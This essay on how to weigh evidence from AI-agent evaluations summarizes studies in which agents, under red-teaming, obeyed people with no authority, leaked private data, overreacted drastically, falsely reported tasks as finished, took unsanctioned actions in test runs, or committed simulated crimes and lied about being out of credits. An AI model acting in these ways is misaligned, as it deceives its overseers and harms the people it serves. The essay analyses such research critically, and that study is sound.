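Some researchers design their studies from the start to show that something is possible. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues placed six AI agents in a live laboratory setting for two weeks early that year and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. All six agents used the OpenClaw scaffold, four with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two with Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine with persistent storage. They could run any command, edit their own instructions, send email, and chat with people and sometimes with other agents on Discord, a messaging service.

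The two weeks began with a simple exercise in which the agents were given only the names of lab members and had to email them. After that, the volunteer researchers could try whatever they liked. Shapira and colleagues looked for failures that come from combining a model with tools, memory, communication and delegated authority. They left out familiar weaknesses of language models, such as making up facts in conversation, unless these put real users at risk.

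The paper reports eleven case studies in which agents took instructions from people who had no authority over them, disclosed private information, wasted resources, or greatly overreacted to a problem. In several cases, an agent reported a task as finished when it was not. The paper also describes five attempts that failed because the agents refused or noticed something suspicious. The full record of the Discord conversations is public.

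Shapira and colleagues argue that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes a lot of evidence. They say they did not try to estimate failure rates. Their method suits the search for vulnerabilities, because twenty people improvising attacks will find weak spots that a fixed test would miss. It is a poor source of failure rates, because the researchers chose the targets, changed tactics when one did not work, and selected representative cases to report.

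The eleven cases refute the claim that agents with this kind of access always act only for their owners, and the five failed attempts refute the claim that anyone who tries can make such agents misbehave. Any stronger claim needs more evidence. For example, when Shapira and colleagues write that agents complied with most of the requests from outsiders in one case study, "most" refers only to the requests that these researchers happened to make.

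Duhem's problem appears here too, because the setup was messy. Agents often got stuck during configuration, and people had to install software by hand or call in other coding agents. OpenClaw's scheduling features, meant to let the agents act on their own, often failed, and the team installed a newer version during the study. Shapira and colleagues accept that these faults may partly explain why the agents showed so little initiative, but report no increase in initiative after the repair. In one case study, an agent took a drastic step partly because it lacked the ordinary tool for the job. That case still shows that this configuration can cause damage, but it is weaker evidence that the model would do the same with a proper set of tools.

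### How an existence claim grows in retelling

A month later, Ruan (2026) stated the findings of *Agents of Chaos* more strongly than the paper itself did. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* cites them to support a proposal for governing AI agents through contracts recorded on a blockchain. Ruan works for the NetX Foundation, whose technology the proposal uses.

Ruan describes sixteen case studies that document a range of structural failures. Shapira and colleagues do number their cases from 1 to 16, but they separate eleven case studies from five failed attempts in which the agents held up. Ruan's summary leaves out this distinction.

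The summary also changes the kind of claim the study supports. Ruan groups the study with other work that "quantifies" a gap in reliability "with precision", and later says that such studies together give the problem "definitive grounding". Some of the other work reports rates, including a benchmark in which attacks succeeded about 84% of the time. *Agents of Chaos* does not report rates, as Shapira and colleagues said themselves.

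The third change, which is harder to spot, turns a rule for choosing cases into a finding about causes. Ruan says the study shows that the failures arise from the agentic layer and not from the deficiencies of individual models. But Shapira and colleagues had decided in advance to concentrate on failures of the agentic layer and filtered out most others, so they could hardly have found anything else.

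Summaries can mislead without bad faith. They often drop conditions to save space, and without its conditions, a claim that something is possible reads like a claim about how agents generally behave. A reader who learns of a study through a later paper should check the original for its stated aim and for what it reports about failed attempts.

### When an existence proof tells us little

The obvious objection is that existence proofs are easy to produce. With enough attempts and help, somebody can get an agent to do almost anything once, and a determined attacker can get it to do something stupid. An existence proof is valid but nearly worthless if everyone already expected the result or if the experimenters set up conditions that no one will ever meet.

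A genuine instance of something raises the probability that it is possible to 1, whatever the probability was before. This changes very little for someone who already put it at 95%, but a great deal for someone who put it at 5%. The value of an existence proof therefore depends on who doubted the claim beforehand.

Unfortunately, surprising instances are also those where error is the likeliest explanation. Let *q* be the probability that the thing is possible, as judged before the report. Let *r* be the chance of seeing such a report if it is possible, and *f* the chance of seeing one if it is not, because of a mistake or undisclosed help. By Bayes' rule, the probability after the report is

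*qr* / (*qr* + (1 − *q*)*f*).

Suppose, for illustration, that a run has probability *r* = 0.5 of reporting success if a result is possible, and probability *f* = 0.05 if it is not. After a report of success, someone who was 90% confident that the result is possible should be about 99% confident. Someone who started at 5% should end at about 34%, so the report alone should not convince them. If careful checking cuts *f* to 0.005, that person should end at about 84%. Checking matters most for the claims that people found hardest to believe.

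The compiler did well by this standard. Carlini writes that he did not expect anything like it to be possible so early in 2026, but he wrote this afterwards and works for the company that sells the model. A forecast recorded before the project would have been better evidence. The failures of earlier models at the same project are stronger evidence that the result was in doubt. A second compiler from agents of similar strength, even an impressive one, would now add little evidence about what is possible. The results in *Agents of Chaos* are more mixed. Few people who follow the subject would have been surprised that a persistent stranger can mislead an agent. The case of an agent that reacted out of all proportion to a problem, then reported a success that the state of the system contradicted, is more informative.

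An instance produced under contrived conditions refutes a claim only if the claim covers those conditions. "This agent never discloses its owner's private data" covers every situation, so a disclosure caused by an expert's trap refutes it. The same disclosure may not refute the narrower claim that the agent does not disclose private data in ordinary office use. Shapira and colleagues defend their adversarial setting by arguing that agents open to the public will inevitably meet people who try to break them. That argument is persuasive for agents that accept messages from anyone, but much less so for an agent that answers only to one person on a private machine.

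The value of a rare success also depends on whether anyone can recognize it. If an agent succeeds on average once in a hundred attempts, a hundred independent attempts have about a 63% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). With a compiler, that could be useful, since tests would pick out the good version. With a privacy policy or medical advice, an expert would have to judge each attempt, so the hundred attempts would mostly create work. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators who report a best case also report, where they can afford it, the success rate per dollar or the chance of at least one success in many attempts.

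A single instance can be enough for someone defending a system to act on. An engineer who learns that a stranger once obtained private emails from an agent can close the gap without knowing whether this happens in 2% or 60% of attempts. The engineer needs the rate when there are forty such gaps and time to close only five, because it helps in choosing which ones to close.

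## Judging what a failure shows

If nobody had restarted OpenClaw when it crashed during the iPhone app run, the app might never have reached the App Store, and a reader might have wrongly concluded that AI agents cannot publish apps. One success proves that a configuration can do something, but one failure does not prove that it can't, because the cause may be the prompt, the scaffold, the budget, bad luck, or an obstacle unrelated to the task.

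*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes six agents, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code, that tried to turn four machine learning ideas into research papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth became a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for research by AI systems. Any one of the three failures alone would have suggested that these agents could not get a paper into that conference.

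### What a failed run does to the odds

A failure is still evidence. How strong it is depends on how likely the agent was to succeed if it had the ability. Let *a* be the probability, before the run, that a configuration can do the task, and let *s* be the chance that it succeeds in a run like this one if it can. A configuration that can't do the task always fails, so by Bayes' rule the probability after one failure that it can do the task is

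*a*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *as*).

Suppose that *a*, the prior probability that the agent is capable, is 0.5. If a capable agent would succeed nine times in ten with the given setup, one failure lowers that probability to about 9%. If poor tools and a tight budget would make even a capable agent fail four times in five, one failure lowers it only to about 44%. A second failure would lower it to about 39% if the two failures were independent, but would hardly change it if the same broken tool caused both.

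Evaluators who want a failure to be informative therefore have to make *s* high. They need to elicit the agent's best work, remove incidental obstacles, find out where the run failed, and try a second configuration.

### Two research questions and two rejections

The CRUX team took all four steps in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The team drew the main research question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the researchers who wrote the paper then graded the agent's manuscript as if they were reviewing it for the conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation. The compiler and SQLite projects could not rule out that an agent had looked up or remembered existing work, but a shadow evaluation can, because the findings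 are unpublished.

The first question was whether people can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and whether such adjustments can be combined. The second was how to build an alarm for a type of neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off only when new data differ from the training examples in a way that makes the predictions less accurate.

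For the main runs, the team used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each agent had a Linux machine, the open web, $3,000 for model calls, and separate credits for GPUs to run machine learning experiments. The team set a five-day deadline and later extended it to six days. Each agent could start subagents, check its remaining time and money at any moment, and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The graders gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject"). They rated their own confidence at 4 and 5 out of 5.

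Kirgis and colleagues base their findings on five runs. Two were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off, and the team did not think the results were good enough to send to the graders. Two were the main runs. In the fifth, GPT-5.6 Sol worked on the alarm question in Codex, the scaffold made by its developer, OpenAI. The five do not include an early pilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, which the team dropped because it could not use OpenClaw effectively. The team attributed that failure to the combination of model and scaffold, so it reveals little about the model.

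### Eliciting the agent's best work

The researchers put a lot of effort into elicitation. The papers' authors helped set budgets they thought sufficient for the question. The researchers read the pilot logs, added instructions to correct the faults they found, and raised the model's reasoning to the second-highest setting, because runs at the highest setting often timed out. They also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the scaffold, but it made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems.

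Higher reasoning effort did help. The pilot agents had skimmed the literature and written papers that the team found inscrutable. The later failures are more informative because the team had already corrected at least one cause of poor work. They still call for caution, because changing one setting visibly improved the work and changing others might too.

In the pilots, the agents settled on an approach too early, so the team barred them from writing the paper during the first 48 hours, but a subagent could lift this restriction if it rated the exploration as sufficient. In the personality run, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. It got encouraging results from the first method, dropped the other two, and stopped exploring after about five hours. The team could easily have also tested a restriction that no subagent could lift.

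The team also gave the agents no guidance specific to the two questions, so that the results would not depend on a tailored scaffold. This makes the study a good test of whether general-purpose agents can do such work, but a weaker test of whether any agent built on this model could, because a developer who wanted a good paper would use every trick specific to the question. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report in *Nature*, mentions an expert who thinks that a scaffold with tighter constraints would solve some of the problems. Kapoor's team told *Nature* that it was still improving the scaffold.

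### Removing incidental obstacles

If an evaluator leaves an incidental obstacle such as a broken login in place, the run may measure only the obstacle, but if the evaluator removes too much, people end up doing part of the task. It is sensible to remove obstacles and list each removal, as the team did.

Kirgis and colleagues record three interventions. They fixed a fault in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours, and asked the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. The last two helped with the task itself, because judging when a paper is finished and writing it clearly are parts of research. This help does not undermine a finding of failure, because the agents failed even with it. If the papers had succeeded, readers would have had to consider how much of the success came from the help.

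The OpenClaw fault is more troublesome. The scaffold mishandled data that Anthropic attaches to its models' reasoning, and the session crashed. The team's fix restarted the session, so the agent lost the context it had built up and had to resume from its project files and a short summary of the error. This happened 14 times in the alarm run and five times in the personality run.

The team's argument that the restarts mattered little is weak. It rests on the two runs differing sharply in restarts but not in the quality of the paper or the way they failed. But there are only two runs, on different questions, and the one with more restarts scored lower. Both runs may also have had enough restarts to do damage. Losing context could plausibly make an agent forget a page limit or an abandoned idea worth reopening, both of which are among the failures the team reports. The run in Codex is better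 evidence that the restarts were not the main cause, since the fault behind them came from the way OpenClaw handled Anthropic's models.

### Finding where the run broke

A score of 1 out of 6 shows that a paper was bad but not which part of the work went wrong. The logs let the team follow the work from stage to stage.

The early stages went well. Both graders were impressed by the literature review and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches. The engineering also worked. The agents ran hundreds of experiments, and when a missing directory kept crashing four rented GPU machines, an agent found the cause and fixed it.

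The agents' trouble began when they tested their ideas on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. They gave up each hypothesis when a test failed. In the alarm run, the agent tried six approaches in the first fourteen hours and no others, though it had more than a hundred hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of alarm it had been looking for could not exist.

The agents failed despite receiving feedback. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper rejected every draft over about fifteen rounds, often for the same reasons that the human graders gave later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. The team could not tell whether the reviewer was perceptive or just negative about everything, because it had no good paper to test the reviewer on.

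*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes runs in which agents chose their own question while a second AI system criticized the work. The second system made between 21 and 26 points per run, and the agents adopted most of them. In every run, the criticism changed how the agents measured and compared things, but it never changed their question. This suggests that agents act on criticism of details more readily than on criticism that would make them start again. Keeping the question is not by itself evidence of a fault, since it may have been the best one available.

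The task's design determines how much such a diagnosis can reveal. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark in which an earlier paper's author supplies the direction for new research, notes that if an agent picks its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. The shadow evaluations also supplied the question, so a bad choice of topic cannot explain the low scores. But they required a paper and gave the agents no way to report that they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the agent in the alarm run wrote up a negative result. An agent allowed to stop might have acted more sensibly, but it would still have left the question unanswered.

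The logs show where the work went wrong more clearly than why. The team describes the fault as a lack of creative problem solving, while some coauthors prefer to call it faulty reasoning or being locked into an early belief, and the logs are consistent with all three descriptions.

### Trying a second configuration

The scaffold can greatly change a model's score, as it did for Devstral-2, and it can also change which of two models does better. In ShellBench, a test of everyday tasks involving emails, calendars and receipts, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a scaffold called Pi but lost to it in Claude Code, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*. Someone who tested the models in only one of these scaffolds could have wrongly assumed that the ranking held in the other.

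The CRUX team's second configuration, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, also failed on the alarm question. Again, the agent's experiments were too small to support firm conclusions, and it contributed nothing new. However, it found and used a real dataset containing a shift, an improvement over the OpenClaw agents, which had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts.

The two configurations had opposite budget problems, though. The OpenClaw agents spent well under half of their $3,000, while the Codex agent spent all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Most of its money went to trying out hypotheses, and when it began to scale up a promising one, it had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. Kirgis and colleagues argue that more resources would not have changed the main results, partly because the agents did not use what they had. That argument holds for the two main runs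 but not for the Codex run. The Codex agent managed its budget badly, but a larger budget might have produced a better paper.

Changing the model and scaffold together was a reasonable way to check whether the failure belonged to one combination. The second failure makes it unlikely that a fault in OpenClaw or a quirk of Opus 4.8 is the whole explanation. Features shared by both configurations could still be causes, including the question, nearly all of the instructions, the $3,000 limit and the requirement to produce a paper. The team also put less work into the Codex scaffold than into OpenClaw. A success in the second configuration would have refuted the claim of inability, but it would not have shown whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. Chen and colleagues note that it has become harder to attribute a change in performance to one component of an agent.

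In the first CRUX run, an agent with Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw published an iPhone app, as Kapoor and colleagues reported, so the scaffold could support days of work on at least one task. The run serves as a partial positive control. Laboratories use positive controls to check that their equipment works, by testing a sample that should give a positive result. The app run is only a partial control because a scaffold can be good at filling in forms and waiting for Apple's review without being good at research.

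### Most-likely and least-likely cases

Political scientists often have only one country or one war to study, so they have thought carefully about when a single case can be strong evidence. In 1975, Harry Eckstein proposed looking for cases that give a theory an especially easy or hard test. In a most-likely case, the theory should hold if it holds anywhere, so a failure there counts heavily against it. In a least-likely case, the theory should hold only if it is very strong, so a success there supports it well. One of his examples was Robert Michels's study of European socialist parties, which were run by small groups of leaders even though they preached democracy. If oligarchy develops even in those parties, it probably develops in most organizations.

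Jack Levy later named the reasoning behind least-likely cases the "Sinatra inference", after the song about New York in which the singer expects to succeed anywhere if he succeeds there. The inverse applies to most-likely cases: a theory that fails in the easiest place probably fails everywhere. In the formula above, *s* is close to 1 for a most-likely case, so a single failure lowers the odds a lot.

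Critics mainly object that the expectation is itself a judgment. Someone has to decide whether a case is easy or hard, often after learning the result, and a researcher who wants a finding to look important has a reason to exaggerate how surprising it was. Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba also argued in *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994) that one case can rarely settle a theory, because outcomes usually have several causes, researchers make measurement errors, and chance plays a part. All of these objections apply to agent runs.

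The Sinatra inference requires ranking tasks by difficulty, and the human ranking is a poor guide for AI agents. In the shadow evaluations, the agents could repair crashing GPU machines but could not keep a paper to nine pages. An agent's ability to build a compiler therefore does not show that it can follow a page limit. Kirgis and colleagues point to SimpleBench, a set of trick questions on which language models still had room to improve even though they had reached the top of much more technical tests. The inference is much safer when the two cases differ in only one respect. For example, an agent that fails a task with ten days and a tested scaffold will probably also fail it with the same scaffold and only two days.

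### What the forecasts add

Writing down the expectation before the run answers part of the critics' objection. The team surveyed twelve of its collaborators before sharing any results. The collaborators knew the details of the scaffold but, as a group, did not know the research questions. The survey questions about events asked whether an event would appear in the log of at least one paper.

| Forecast | Respondents' view | What happened |
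|---|---|---|
| At least a weak accept from the original authors | Median probability 30% | No. The scores were 2 and 1 out of 6 |
| A novel, defensible answer, or one that impresses the reviewer, without an acceptable finished paper | Median probability 60% | Doubtful. The graders found some minor results interesting, but the agents answered neither question |
| Shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes. The agents dropped hypotheses after small tests |
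| A loop of errors that the agent cannot resolve | 9 of 11 expected one | No, by the team's reading. The agents overcame every obstacle except the OpenClaw fault |
| Selective reporting of results | 7 of 11 expected it | The team found no significant deception, but one grader suspected choices made after seeing the results |
| Obvious formatting errors | 7 of 11 expected them | Yes. Both papers exceeded the page limit |

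The median respondent already thought a weak accept was unlikely, so the rejections were not failures in a most-likely case and should not have changed that person's mind much. They should have mattered a great deal to the one respondent who had put the chance at 95%. A clear failure to meet the lower standard would have been more informative, because the median respondent expected the agents to meet it. But that standard is vague enough that people could disagree about whether they did.

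The engineering result was the main surprise, because most respondents expected the agents to get stuck in errors and the agents did not. Judged by this group's expectations, that is close to a success in a least-likely case, and it is stronger evidence of ability than the rejections are of inability. The respondents were partly right, though, since the team had to repair the OpenClaw fault by hand.

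The survey is a limited measure of expectations. All the respondents were collaborators of the team, and they had little confidence in their answers. David Africa, who reviewed the personality paper, was also a respondent, so he both forecast and graded results. When asked whether a stronger scaffold could fix a failure to meet the lower standard, three respondents said yes, eight said maybe and one said no. So before the experiment, only one of the twelve would have treated such a failure as a clear sign of the models' own limits.

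### The headline "can't yet"

The essay that accompanied the paper is titled *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Read literally, this is a claim about every current agent. The subtitle refers to early evidence from two case studies, and the text calls the findings tentative. The paper's conclusion that the agents "struggle with critical parts of the research lifecycle" is more cautious than the essay's title.

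The paper's limitations narrow the headline in several ways:

- The team studied two questions, both chosen to represent experimental work at the level of a top conference. The agents might do better at research that needs less originality.
- The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Africa added a side comment that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", and said he would leave it out of a real review. A rival approach might seem worse to such a grader than to a neutral one.
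- The team could not test Anthropic's strongest model on the task, because Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.
- Members of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves at a runaway pace, and they acknowledge that this could affect their design and interpretation.

Grader bias probably did not decide the result. The graders' main complaints were about reasoning that anyone can check, and the AI reviewer raised many of them too. The team also published the reviews and invited other experts to judge the work.

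The agent in the alarm run tested a few signals from inside the network, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, agreed from experience that those particular signals don't work, but called the general conclusion "a huge leap". Concluding from two rejected papers that agents can't do open-ended research would be the same kind of leap. The team has more evidence than the agent had, because it also has the logs, the second configuration and the pilots, but it tried only a few of the possible ways to set up such an agent.

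The word "yet" also means the claim may stop being true. In IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety recalls that a year earlier the best agent could do only 2.5% of a set of freelance jobs. The best agents now produce passable work on about a fifth of them. Kirgis and colleagues planned follow-up experiments with Opus 5 and Fable 5, more runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and better scaffolds. According to Huxiu, Kapoor told *Nature* that he thinks the full automation of open-ended research is still a long way off. Two failed attempts with models from one summer can't establish that forecast.

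A more accurate headline would be "In mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 in a general-purpose scaffold, with six days and $3,000 for model calls, did the engineering for two research projects but wrote papers that the original researchers rejected. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had similar trouble with one of the two questions."

### A study with 936 agents

A much larger study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, appeared in November 2026. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) summarizes it. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a server for papers and a chat workspace, and wrote 936 studies. People chose the broad topics and supplied computers and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

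Unlike the shadow evaluations, the larger study let agents choose their own hypotheses, and nobody had a finished human answer to the same question. The agents still failed in similar ways. They ran experiments and checked numbers well but were poor at interpreting the results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was none, which is close to the error Nguyen criticized. When an editor turned the major criticisms of the papers into scripts and ran them on the original data, 77 of 156 headline conclusions did not hold up.

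The agents also introduced few new ideas. The researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies on continual learning (teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones) with 166 human papers on the subject. According to Maier, 20% of the agents' studies introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 90% of the human papers (89% according to Times Higher Education). The comparison favors the humans because leading conferences had accepted all 166 of their papers, but nobody had screened out the agents' weaker studies.

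A second comparison, with 202 ordinary human preprints, showed much smaller gaps. Two Gemini models that did not know who had written the papers scored the human work 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale and the agents' work about 2 points higher for experimental rigor. The rigor advantage may not be typical of the agents, since their overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. AI judges are also a doubtful measure of scientific quality. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with scientists who rated research ideas based on their own papers. Experts graded only two papers in the shadow evaluations, while the larger study covered hundreds of papers without equally close expert grading.

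The November study makes the diagnosis from the shadow evaluations more credible, because similar faults appeared in agents that other people had set up for other questions. It does not make the universal claim more credible. Twenty percent of 125 studies is 25, and if even one of them introduced something that experts would accept as new, agents can sometimes contribute a new idea to AI research. The agents also worked on a narrow range of problems, since most of the experiments used open-weight language models with at most 14 billion parameters. The researchers concluded, according to Times Higher Education, that formulating original questions still depends on people. That is a fair description of what these agents mostly did, but a claim about what agents can do would need a different kind of evidence.

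Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) notes that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and that nobody fully checked those reports. If people helped without the laboratories reporting it, some of the 25 new ideas may not be the agents' own, so each one needs checking before it can prove anything. Such help would make the failures slightly more informative, because the agents would have made those mistakes despite it.

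## Judging how often, how typical and in which direction

The agent in the iPhone app run invented a phone number, which proves that an agent in that configuration can do so. Someone who plans to publish fifty apps with the same configuration needs to know how many of the fifty forms will contain invented details. The run provides only a little evidence about that, as simple arithmetic shows.

### What one run reveals about a rate

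Let *p* be the probability that a run of some configuration contains a certain behavior. A 95% confidence interval is a range of values of *p* that fit the data reasonably well. The exact version excludes a value only if it would give the observed result, or a more extreme one in the same direction, a probability below 2.5%. If *p* were 2%, a single run would have a 2% chance of containing the behavior, so one run that contains it excludes 2%. It also excludes every other value below 2.5%, so the interval is 2.5% to 100%. After one run without the behavior, the interval is 0% to 97.5%.

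The app run could have come from an agent that invents a phone number in one submission out of forty or from one that does so every time. More runs slowly narrow the range of plausible rates.

| Runs | Runs with the behavior | Exact 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% to 97.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 29% to 100% |
| 10 | 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.3% to 44.5% |
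| 10 | 0 | 0% to 31% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |

A Bayesian calculation also gives a single best estimate, but it needs a prior, a view about the rate before the run. A uniform prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally probable. After one occurrence, the probability that the rate lies below *p* becomes *p*², so the mean is two thirds and the central 95% interval runs from about 16% to 99% (the square roots of 0.025 and 0.975). The estimate of two thirds depends heavily on the prior. Someone whose prior was equivalent to having seen the behavior in one of ten earlier runs would move only from 10% to about 18% (two out of eleven).

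If *n* independent runs all lack the behavior, its rate is probably below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. It uses the rate at which *n* clean runs in a row would have a 5% chance of happening. That rate satisfies (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, *p* is about 3/*n*. Thirty clean runs put the rate below about 10%, and 300 put it below about 1%. (These bounds are a little lower than those in the table because the rule puts the whole 5% on one side.) For a single run the shortcut gives a meaningless 300%, and the exact bound is 95%, so an agent that behaved well in its only run might still misbehave in most others.

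By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* includes enough runs to estimate a rate. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs, or 8.2% (exact 95% interval 4.0% to 14.6%). The runs covered seven models under deliberately permissive conditions. The interval applies only to that mix of models and conditions, and it is somewhat too narrow if earlier runs influenced later ones.

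### Counting the runs nobody published

All these figures assume that the run would have reached the reader whatever happened in it. This is often untrue, because people who try an agent many times tend to show others the run with the strange or brilliant moment. If a behavior occurs in 1% of runs, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 independent runs will contain it (1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>).

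The 300 runs can come from different people. If 300 people each try the agent once and only those who see something odd post about it, readers will see a few odd runs, each from someone who honestly reports having tried only once.

Reporting only a selected run can remove nearly all the evidence about how often a behavior occurs. Suppose a reader considers it equally likely that a behavior occurs in 50% of runs or in 1% of them. If someone did one run and would have reported any result, seeing the behavior raises the probability of the higher rate from 50% to 98%. If someone did 300 runs and reported the most vivid example of the behavior, they were almost certain to have an example under the higher rate and 95% likely to have one under the lower rate, so the report raises the probability of the higher rate only to about 51%.

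So it helps to ask the publisher how many comparable runs there were and how they chose this one. A good answer is that they committed beforehand to reporting this particular run. If nobody knows how it was chosen, the run still proves that the behavior is possible, but the intervals above do not apply to it. Selection is less of a concern for ordinary results, such as an agent filling in a form correctly, because few people would search through 300 runs to find one.

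### Ten agents in one town

A single run with many agents can look like a large sample. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town that the startup Emergence AI built to study what agents do over weeks. The town has more than 40 places, over 120 tools, live news, and weather copied from New York. Ten agents live there for fifteen days, each with a role such as risk researcher or conflict mediator. An agent dies if its energy runs out, and recharging costs credits, which agents can earn, receive from others or steal. Agents can publish posts, punch one another, burn down buildings, and pass laws with 70% of the vote. The rules forbid violence, theft and arson.

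The team filled four towns with agents running on a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini) and a fifth with a mixture of the four. The table combines figures from the paper and from Emergence AI's web report, *Emergence World*. Crimes are punches, thefts and acts of arson that succeeded. The last column counts cases in which an agent begged for credits, claiming to have none, when the town's ledger showed that it had some.

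| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0, all dead after about four days | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0, all dead within seven days | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 in the web report, 237 in the paper | 3 of 10 | 7 |

Ten agents in one town give less information than ten separate runs, because they share the town's history. If one of them burns down the library, none of the others can do research there. If one starts stealing, the others may retaliate, copy it or run out of credits. Statisticians measure this loss with the correlation *r* between members of the same group, which is 0 if the agents are no more alike than agents from different towns and 1 if they all do the same thing.

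The average of *n* independent measurements with variance σ² has variance σ²/*n*. If every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of the average grows to σ²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. Dividing σ² by this gives the number of independent measurements that would be equally informative, known as the effective sample size:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

If the correlation *r* between agents in one town is 0.5, ten agents are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding more agents to the town hardly helps, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/*r*. A thousand agents are equivalent to about 2.0. With *r* = 0.1, ten agents are equivalent to about 5.3. The value 0.5 is only an illustration, because one town isn't enough to estimate *r*. Whatever affects all its residents alike doesn't vary within it, so measuring *r* would require several towns of the same kind.

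Events are even less independent than agents. In the mixed town, according to Akkil and colleagues, two agents named Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 crimes. Both ran on Gemini 3 Flash, as did a third agent, Anchor, which committed three. Dividing the Gemini agents' crimes by their actions therefore gives a rate for "Gemini" that mostly describes two agents in one town.

The Claude agents in the same town committed three crimes in 8,168 actions. If each action were an independent trial, the exact 95% interval for the crime rate would be a narrow 0.008% to 0.11%. But one agent, Kade, committed all three crimes, and its assigned role was to take the risks that other agents avoid. Emergence AI suggests that agents which are safe on their own can learn unsafe norms from their neighbors. That may be right, but the crime counts behind the suggestion come from a single agent.

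*ASIWorld*, the survival game in which agents pick their own goals, goes further and puts all the models it compares into a single shared world. This gives every model the same conditions and is a sensible way to study trade and cooperation. But each model's score may depend on which others are present, and a second world with the same models could produce a different ranking.

### What the five towns support

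News coverage treated the towns as a comparison of models. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, reported that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. Riethmüller, in *Research simulation* on the German site heise, described how different models would rule the world.

The developer was more careful, explaining in both of its accounts that it ran each configuration several times, that the numbers varied, and that the published figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues decline to rank the models, and Emergence AI says it draws no causal conclusions about them.

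Neither document stays cautious throughout. Akkil and colleagues define a high crime count as evidence that the model, not the environment, is responsible for the behavior. Emergence AI claims a "fundamental trade-off" between creativity and stability because the Gemini town had the richest conversations and the most violence. With five towns, the town that ranks first on one measure has a one in five chance of ranking first on an unrelated measure.

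The repeated runs that Akkil and colleagues did not publish are the best evidence that the models differ. They report that the overall character of each town was consistent across these runs. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, which they give only as "several". Suppose there were three per model, and all three Grok towns collapsed while all three Claude towns survived. If the model made no difference, the chance that all three collapses among the six towns were Grok's would be 1 in 20. With five towns per model and the same split, it would be 1 in 252. A table with one row for every run would let readers do this calculation with the real numbers.

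Without the repetitions, even the gap between 0 and 683 crimes would be weaker evidence than it looks. Emergence AI believes that agent societies have tipping points, and Akkil and colleagues describe small differences on the first day growing into large ones by the second week. In such a system, one early punch might make a town violent while another town with the same model stays peaceful. If the team's report of consistency is accurate, this did not happen often, and the models probably do behave differently in this game, though the published figures don't show by how much.

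The ranking also depends on what one counts. Grok's 183 crimes in about four days and Gemini's 683 in fifteen both come to roughly 46 a day, so the gap between their totals mostly reflects how long the towns lasted. The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed false claims of poverty. The team chose cheap models because of the workload, so the results compare particular versions, some of them their makers' small, fast ones, rather than Claude, Grok and Gemini in general.

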